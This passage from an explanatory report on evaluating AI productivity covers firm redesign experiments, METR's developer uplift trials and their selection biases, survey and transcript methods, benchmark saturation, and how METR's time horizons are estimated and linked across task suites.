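The benefit of AI is 0.37 for people working alone and 0.15 for pairs, and the figure for pairs could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who kept the company's usual pairs and added AI might well have reported that it made little difference. But one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, so the company could have had similar quality from half as many people. To find that out, the evaluator would have had to test people working alone with AI, which the company didn't normally have them do.

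If the company develops only its best ideas, it may be right to keep the pairs. Of the proposals from pairs with AI, 15% were among the best tenth of all proposals, compared with 8% for one person with AI and about 6% for people working alone without AI. However, the difference between 15% and 8% is not quite statistically significant. People with AI correctly picked the best of their own five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs without AI.

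A one-day workshop among people who mostly didn't know each other provides little evidence about what would happen over a year. Participants didn't have to build the product, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the workshop also left out the repeated rounds of revision and the long-running coordination problems of ordinary work.

### Experiments that vary the redesign

A good way to test whether reorganisation brings the gains is to give every firm the same AI and encourage only some to reorganise. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) did this with 515 start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production*. All the start-ups received AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. In a series of workshops, the firms encouraged to reorganise studied cases of companies that had reorganised their production around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design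 Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

One case in Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* is a company that collects unpaid invoices. Clerks used to move information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. The company had AI do the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions.

By the end of the programme, the treated firms had found 44% more uses for AI, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.1. They had completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to have paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They said they needed 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour was about the same.

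An evaluator who counted completed tasks would have put the benefit at 12%, while one who looked at revenue would have put it at 90%. Neither is a safe estimate for a typical firm. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a few successes can raise the average a lot when most start-ups earn little. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it measures what firms with AI gain from knowing how others had reorganised, not what they gain from AI itself. The median start-up had four people, according to Nielsen, and a bank with thousands of staff and decades of established procedure has much more to undo.

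Redesigning work can also make it worse. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap the same AI assistant and had them work in pairs on a one-page plan. Some pairs worked however they liked. Others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask the assistant to write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this routine produced far fewer documents, and their documents were of lower quality.

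The routine itself may not have caused the poor result. Of the 165 people in that group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never connected with their partner and only 37 followed the routine as intended. The free-form pairs also worked in the morning and the pairs given the routine in the afternoon, so tiredness or technical trouble later in the day could explain part of the difference. The experiment mostly measured the first half-hour of a new procedure, when one would expect it to go badly.

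New companies offer another kind of evidence, because they have no old workflow to replace. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared American start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and period. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, but investors valued them about as highly. This wasn't an experiment, and enthusiasm about AI may have raised the valuations. Kim and Koning also find that much of the difference comes from building AI into the product rather than into the way people work. An established firm therefore can't assume that cutting a quarter of its staff would have the same result.

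### What to record, and for how long

An evaluator needs measurements detailed enough to tell whether the work has changed, as well as the output. She should start measuring before anyone gets the AI system and include everybody in the workflow, even people who will never use it.

| What to record | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time by activity | Software logs, or questions at random moments | Where the saved time went |
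| Handoffs | The time at which each person passes work on and the next one starts it | Whether a faster step only lengthens the queue for the next |
| Checking and repair | Minutes spent reviewing AI output, and errors that come back later | Whether AI has removed work or moved it |
| Who does what | A monthly list of each person's tasks | Whether jobs have changed |
| Effort spent on redesign | Hours of training, planning and trying out new procedures | Whether a dip in output is an investment |

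Software logs alone are not enough to measure how work is reorganised. Dillon and colleagues could see from logs that regular Copilot users gained almost four hours a week free of email, in blocks of at least half an hour, but not what the users did with that time.

How long to keep recording depends on who has to change. In the Copilot study, time spent on email fell within the first month and stayed down, so a few months should be enough for habits that people control themselves. Meetings had not changed after six months. A year seems a sensible minimum for changes that a team must agree on, and several years for changes to jobs or departments. These periods should start when people begin using the new workflow, which may be long after the firm buys the licences. The baseline must also be long enough to include predictable peaks, such as the end of the financial year.

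Before-and-after records can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the redesign. Reorganising work often helps without any AI, for example by removing an approval that nobody needed. Suppose the insurance company has many offices like the one above and randomly assigns each to one of four arrangements. The figures are claims settled per week once everyone has got used to the change.

| | Old workflow | New workflow |
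|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 115 |
| With AI | 105 | 130 |

An evaluator who compared the first office with the last would credit AI with 30 extra claims, but the redesign alone adds 15 of them. AI adds 5 claims in the old workflow and 15 in the new one, so an evaluator who tests it only in the old workflow will find a third of the benefit it brings in the new one. If the new workflow is impossible without AI, she can't fill the upper right-hand cell and should report the 30 as the joint effect of AI and the redesign.

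Assigning whole offices requires more people than assigning individuals, because colleagues tend to have similar results. If each office has m people and the correlation between colleagues' results is ρ, the study needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people for the same precision. Farach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 within their pairs. With the same correlation in offices of ten, the company would need 1 + 9 × 0.14 ≈ 2.3 times as many people. Scattering the licences across offices would give more precise results for the same number of people, but only about the old workflow.

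### When waiting becomes an excuse

A sceptic can object that this argument makes AI impossible to fault. Any gain a study finds is credited to AI, while a failure to find one is explained by saying the firm hasn't reorganised yet. Hinton's reply that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction has the same weakness, since it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Electrification is also a biased example, because historians study it for having succeeded. They are less likely to write about machines that firms spent ten years reorganising around and then scrapped.

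The objection is a good one, and the insurance company can meet it by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. It might write down that it will merge two approval steps by June and that every office in the trial will have used the new workflow for six months by December. It would also record its forecast that AI will increase the number of claims settled in that workflow by at least 10%. If the whole 95% confidence interval in December lies below 10%, the forecast was wrong. If the interval runs from 2% to 18%, the trial was too small to tell whether the forecast was right, and the company should say so rather than call it a success or a failure.

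An evaluator can check the J-curve's predictions before the final result. If a dip in output reflects investment, the records should show hours spent on training and redesign, and handoffs and job descriptions should be changing. If output falls and none of this is happening, the more likely explanation is that the AI system is slowing people down.

The company may also reach December without having merged the approval steps. The trial will then have measured AI only in the old workflow, where it adds 5%. Managers may still believe that the redesign will pay off, but until they have tried it, they should compare the price of the system with the 5%.

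## Finding a baseline when people no longer work without AI

The insurance company's trial needs some offices that will settle claims without AI for months. Such offices become hard to find once staff rely on AI. METR had this problem with software developers. After running one trial in early 2025, it started another that August, but by then so many developers objected to working without AI that METR judged the new data unreliable.

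### Slower with AI in early 2025

For the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, each a regular contributor to a large open-source project (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Some earlier trials had counted lines of code or finished pull requests, which can rise just because AI writes wordier code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. Defining the tasks before the coin toss avoids this problem.

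If the coin flip meant AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's models of the time. If AI wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally, so the baseline wasn't completely free of AI.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues estimated:

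log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not. The change in time, e^β − 1, was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

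The 19% slowdown was measured among people who knew their code extremely well, using tools that are now nearly two years old. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what trials with other people and conditions might have found at the time. It puts the probability that AI slowed developers down on average at between 66% and 79%, depending on how much results are assumed to vary between trials. A single trial can't show this variation, so the range rests on assumptions, some borrowed from medicine and economics. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 19% as a general fact about programming in 2025.

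### Six faults in the second trial

The second trial used the same design with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). With AI allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%) and new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but because of faults in the data, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by more than these figures suggest.

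A growing number of developers declined to join the trial, saying they wouldn't do half of their work without AI. These developers expected the most from AI, so the trial probably understates the gain for developers in general. This inference assumes that expectations are a fair guide to real gains, but in the first trial developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

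Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured gain too small.

The pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who values her time at $100 an hour would have gained $50 for each hour she spent on a slow unaided task at the old rate, but would lose $50 at the new one, so she has a reason to withhold such tasks or not take part. The lower pay therefore pushes the estimate down too, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

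Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks they finished without AI are easier on average than those they finished with it, so the measured gain from AI is too small. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects for this only where they foresaw the difficulty. In the first trial, developers left only seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it.

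Time is hard to log when a developer sets an agent to work on one task and does something else while she waits. Logging the whole wait overstates the time the task took with AI, which makes the gain look too small. Logging only the minutes she spent typing instructions makes the gain look too large, because it leaves out the interruptions to her other work. An evaluator can't tell which error is bigger without knowing how people filled in their logs.

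**The kind and quality of work changed.** Some developers had moved towards tasks that suit AI, where the time saved can exceed the gain in value. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed when they used AI. Comparing times understates the benefit of AI if they worked more thoroughly with it, and overstates the benefit if their work was sloppier.

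METR considers the missing developers and the withheld tasks the most serious faults, so it thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain.

### How much withholding can hide

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
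|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 | 14.4 | 10% |
| Two that suit AI | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| All ten | 56 | 18.4 | 67% |

If she withholds the two long tasks, a trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 67%. METR's formula averages proportional changes, which gives long and short tasks equal weight. It would produce a saving of 42% for all ten tasks, but this would also fall to 10% without the two long ones.

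Whether 10% is wrong depends on what she did before she had AI. If the two long tasks were part of her job, the trial misses most of her uplift on old tasks. If she would never have spent 20 hours on either, they aren't old tasks, and 10% is the right saving for her old tasks. An evaluator should therefore ask people whether they would have done the withheld tasks without AI.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to estimate how much the selection might matter. AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So developers' expectations partly predicted the savings, which supports METR's view of the bias. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference, and didn't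 estimate the uncertainty.

The developer who gained most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD calls this a rough illustration, and it can't serve as an upper limit, because a task that takes two hours instead of 20 saves 90%, far more than anything TFD assumed.

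An evaluator can put limits on the damage if she knows how much work is missing. Let m be the missing share of the hours that all the work would take by hand, and let r and q be the time with AI, as a fraction of the time without it, for the observed and the missing work:

overall fraction = (1 − m) × r + m × q

Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks a trial observes, but developers withheld 30% of the work from the trial. If AI saves no time on the withheld work, the overall saving is 4%. If it saves 90% there, the overall saving is 31%. METR reports how many developers withheld tasks but not how much work those tasks contained, so nobody can calculate these limits for its trial. In a new trial, developers could record every task they withhold and forecast how long it would take without AI.

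### Changing the experiment

METR's newest trial gave everyone the same task, so nobody could withhold the work that suits AI best. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning adapts a trained AI model to a particular purpose.) Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

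Nobody in this trial had to work without AI, which makes recruitment easier. But the 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, not the gain from having AI at all. If people with Opus 4.6 were three times as fast as people with no AI, people with Fable 5 would be 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 times as fast. Statisticians link price indexes from different periods in much the same way. However, the trial didn't measure how much faster people work with Opus 4.6 than with no AI. It was also a pilot with a single task. People can measure every attempt at that task by running the script, so it probably suits AI better than most research does.

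*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks, with an estimate of how long each takes a person without AI. A basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might take 80 hours. Whenever a new model comes out, engineers do the tasks with it. With 50 tasks that take an hour each, this would cost about $10,000 per model. The cost is low because nobody repeats the tasks without AI, but any error in the estimated times makes the measured uplift wrong. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours, the true uplift for that task is half the reported one.

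Another weakness of fixed tasks is that participants rarely know them well. In the first METR trial, AI seemed to slow developers more on familiar kinds of work. In an earlier experiment, people wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. People may therefore gain more from AI on a set of unfamiliar tasks than they do in their own jobs.

Another design assigns each person to do all their work either with AI or without it, so people can't withhold only the tasks they would hate to do by hand. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues used this design in three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with AI completed 26% more tasks. Those experiments tested early assistants, which people could give up without much regret. Today, a developer who won't do half of her tasks without AI is even less likely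 to agree to do all of them without it. This design also needs more people, because it can't compare each person's work with AI to their own work without it.

METR is also considering short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. More people will give up AI for two days than for two months, and fewer will abandon tasks halfway. But the cost rises as AI improves. If each task takes one hour with AI and ten without, and half the tasks are done each way, ten of every eleven paid hours go to unaided work. Short trials also have to leave out long tasks, where several agents working at once might help most.

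Trials that take AI away can overstate its uplift because people are out of practice at working without it, as Becker and colleagues warned. Suppose a report took an analyst 60 minutes before she had AI, and now takes her 40 minutes with AI and 75 without. Her uplift is 1.5 measured against her old time and 1.9 measured against her current unaided time. Evaluators can check whether unaided times improve over the first few days and, if they do, let people practise before the timing starts.

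### Using records of ordinary work

Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have to ask anyone to give up AI, but they do have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to make these estimates, and put the time savings of seven staff members at between 1.5 and 13 times. When METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates, the model's were usually within a factor of two or three, and mostly too long. Estimates this rough can distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but they are far too imprecise to show whether AI makes someone 20% faster or 20% slower.

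Transcripts also leave out the hours people spend without AI. If AI makes a researcher 4 times as fast during four hours of coding, and she spends another four hours in meetings, her overall speedup is (4 × 4 + 4)/8 = 2.5 times.

Transcripts can, however, be used to measure work done with several agents at once. METR divided the day into ten-minute periods and counted a period once if the person typed a message in it, no matter how many agents were running. The person with the highest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. A trial that has people do one task at a time could miss the gain from running agents in parallel, although the extra tasks may not be worth much.

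The errors in METR's transcript analysis mostly overstate the gain from AI, while the selection in its second trial understates it. An evaluator who used both methods on the same people could treat the two results as rough upper and lower limits on the gain. METR's own figures can't be used this way because they come from different people.

### Asking people what AI has changed

Surveys are cheaper still. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, they gave a median answer of 3 times.

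Three other questions concerned value, because people with AI may do more tasks that matter less. Workers estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. They also estimated how many people with their skills but no AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

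METR asked about value in several ways, which let it check the answers against each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that she would have produced about half of its value in one month without AI. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR also gave each respondent points for signs of carelessness, such as shares of working time that added up to 150% or more, and removed the ten people with more than five points. About a third of respondents showed no such signs.

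Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the first trial, the developers forecast that AI would save them time and afterwards reported nearly the same saving, although AI had slowed them down.

METR has further reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

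Respondents also recalled a median gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The respondents may have been right, since most of them were not in the trial and did different work. But the survey's estimate of growth since then relies on their memory of a year earlier.

Other surveys give very different impressions. In one by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). AI tools improved over that year, so the real savings probably didn't fall that much. Different developers may have responded, or developers may have begun to measure their savings against working with last year's AI instead of working without AI.

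Executives report even smaller effects from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. METR's respondents answered a different question, since a firm can have a few much faster programmers and hardly any change in its total output. METR suggests asking managers about the value their staff produce, which might correct for workers' optimism. But a manager whose whole team uses AI has no team working without it for comparison either.

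METR proposes asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, which would discourage exaggerated answers. If researchers chose those people at random and paid them what they had asked for, they could also measure unaided work by people who would refuse to join an ordinary trial. Including the keenest users would be expensive, but researchers would know the price.

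### Choosing a baseline that fits the question

"Without AI" can mean several things by now, so an evaluator should report which baseline she used. The best one depends on the decision.

| Question | Baseline | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| How much has AI changed our work since we adopted it? | The same people before they had AI | Time their work before adoption, because nobody can do it afterwards |
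| What would an outage cost? | The same people with AI switched off today | Run short unaided sessions with no practice beforehand |
| Is the new version worth its price? | The same kind of people with the old version | Randomly assign people to the two versions while both are available |

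## Keeping a test suite informative as systems improve

Reusing the same tests for each new version of an AI system makes them less informative over time. Some become saturated, meaning the best systems solve nearly every task. Others no longer resemble the work people do themselves or delegate to AI. Adding harder tasks of the same kind fixes only the saturation.

### Running out of hard questions

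Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to show how test scores usually rise and then level off. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading systems have scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can't go much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, was meant to last longer. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. By April 2026 the leading score was 44.7%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may account for some of the rise.

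The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026, so the new version already leaves limited room for higher scores. Refining a test is still worthwhile, because faulty questions make a system look further from a perfect score than it is. If a tenth of a test's official answers were wrong, a system scoring 74% would have solved 74/90, or 82%, of the sound questions.

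Differences between systems also become harder to detect as scores approach 100%. Suppose one system gets 4% of questions wrong and another gets 2%. The second makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to a buyer. But with 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which system is better.

### Tests built from paid work

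Benchmarks that use real paid work are more likely to suffer from the second problem. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations turn pieces of their own work into tasks. The AI gets a brief, often with reference files, and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Other professionals compare its work with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025, these graders rated the best system's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

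The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

All these scores predate the current generation of systems. But two tests released within weeks of each other produced scores of 47.6% and 2.5%, which shows that a score for "paid work" means little without a description of the work.

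Both benchmarks also fix the brief and the standard of comparison. The AI gets one complete brief and can't ask the client questions or respond to comments on a draft. This can make AI look worse than it is in practice, because many people now work with it through several rounds of correction, but it can also make AI look better, because somebody has already worked out what the client wants. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that when a benchmark specifies the form of the output, its score is weaker evidence of whether a system can decide what to produce.

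The human deliverables were produced when every extra version took hours. A designer who used to send a client one proposal may now send five and let the client combine parts of them. Even if a system matched the old single proposal every time, the evaluator would not know how well it supports the new service.

Anthropic faced both kinds of ageing in a hiring test. Applicants for jobs making software faster had to speed up a program for a simulated chip, and they could use AI. In January 2026, Tristan Hume, who designed the test, explained how successive models had made it too easy. Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all applicants in the time allowed, so Hume made the test harder by starting it where that model began to struggle. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants within the new time limit.

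Hume's third version uses programming puzzles unlike anything in the models' training data. It distinguishes between applicants again, but it resembles the job less than the original did. An employer in this position has to ask whether engineers still do the tested work. If they now delegate most of it to Claude, a better test might have applicants check Claude's solution or decide which program is worth speeding up.

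### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on one benchmark can't be compared with a percentage on another. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing an AI system's ability in human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks where the system has a predicted success rate of 50%.

METR's suite before the November 2026 update had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they could, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and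 used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs the AI on each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the result.

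When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2 for any β. If an AI has a horizon of four hours and β is 1, it should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which here is one hour.

The choice of a 50% or 80% success rate makes a big difference. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A manager who can't easily check the AI's work, or for whom mistakes have serious consequences, should give more weight to the 80% horizon.

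The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon is closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time than to what somebody who knows the project could do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

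### Why the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours

To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it had too few tasks that the AI usually failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that only 19 tasks in the suite had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

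The formula shows why this leaves the upper end so uncertain. With β at 1, an AI with a 24-hour horizon should succeed on 60% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon on 80%. If the suite has ten such tasks, the first AI should complete about six and the second about eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tasks of 100 hours would separate the two much better, with expected success rates of 19% and 39%, but the suite had none.

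With so few long tasks, small choices change the estimates a lot. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14½ hours, to eight or 20 hours. METR (2026) later corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. It then tested how much other changes would affect the estimate for Opus 4.6.

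| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 25–40%, with great uncertainty |

Leakage does not seem to explain the first result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the main ones. Most of the difference comes from a handful of tasks about optimising programs, which the model is particularly good at.

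Counterintuitively, better results on easy tasks can lower the horizon, the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. With a logistic curve, the predicted failure rate on very short tasks is close to zero. When an AI fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Replacing those failures with successes makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

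In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR typically makes about four attempts to time each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

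Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra argues that it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, while a project that takes one person a year usually consists of many shorter pieces. If AI agents can divide a project well and keep good records, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger ones. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team rather than one person.

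### New tasks, new trend

METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. Its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time among the most recent systems fell from 109 days to 89. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second. A forecaster extending the trend for two years would have raised her prediction from about 100 times the starting horizon to almost 300 times.

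The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time more than the revision of the suite does. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's older estimate of seven months with about four months for systems from 2024 and 2025, and about three for systems from 2025 alone. A forecaster who quotes a doubling time should therefore give the version of the suite and the dates of the systems.

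The next major update came in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. January's estimate of the doubling time was shorter, at 89 days, but the tasks and the systems have both changed since then, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

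AI did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by having a program check the answers, but no program can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. An evaluator whose staff mostly do work that a program can't check shouldn't rely on the 3.6-month figure.

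Company data raise the same concern. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam derived the METR figures from another index of AI ability and the companies didn't use METR's tasks or methods. But gaps this large are a strong reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job one can hand over to AI at work.

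### Does human time measure difficulty?

A time horizon is only useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people.

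Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

In its formula, METR assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so their version changes the earlier part of the trend more than the figures for recent systems.

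They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may be flat or steep again among longer tasks, where METR has just extended its suite. Other kinds of work may have no such relationship. They cite research that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economic tasks, so an evaluator should check whether it predicts success in a field such as accounting before calculating a time horizon for that field.

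Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make the longest tasks look too short and could distort the trend.

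A trend that fits past data well may still predict the future poorly. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Linking an old suite to a new one

Suppose the policy analyst's department has a set of test memos that AI now finds too easy, and replaces it with a harder set. Last year's AI scored 80% on the old set. This year's AI scores 60% on the new one. To find out which AI is better, the department can include some of the old tasks in the new set and apply an item-response model, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form:

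log(odds of success) = ability of the AI − difficulty of the task

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result, so the zero point of each task set's scale is arbitrary. If the department puts zero at the average difficulty of each set, last year's AI has an ability of about log(80/20) = 1.4 and this year's has about log(60/40) = 0.4. These figures are on different scales, so they can't yet be compared.

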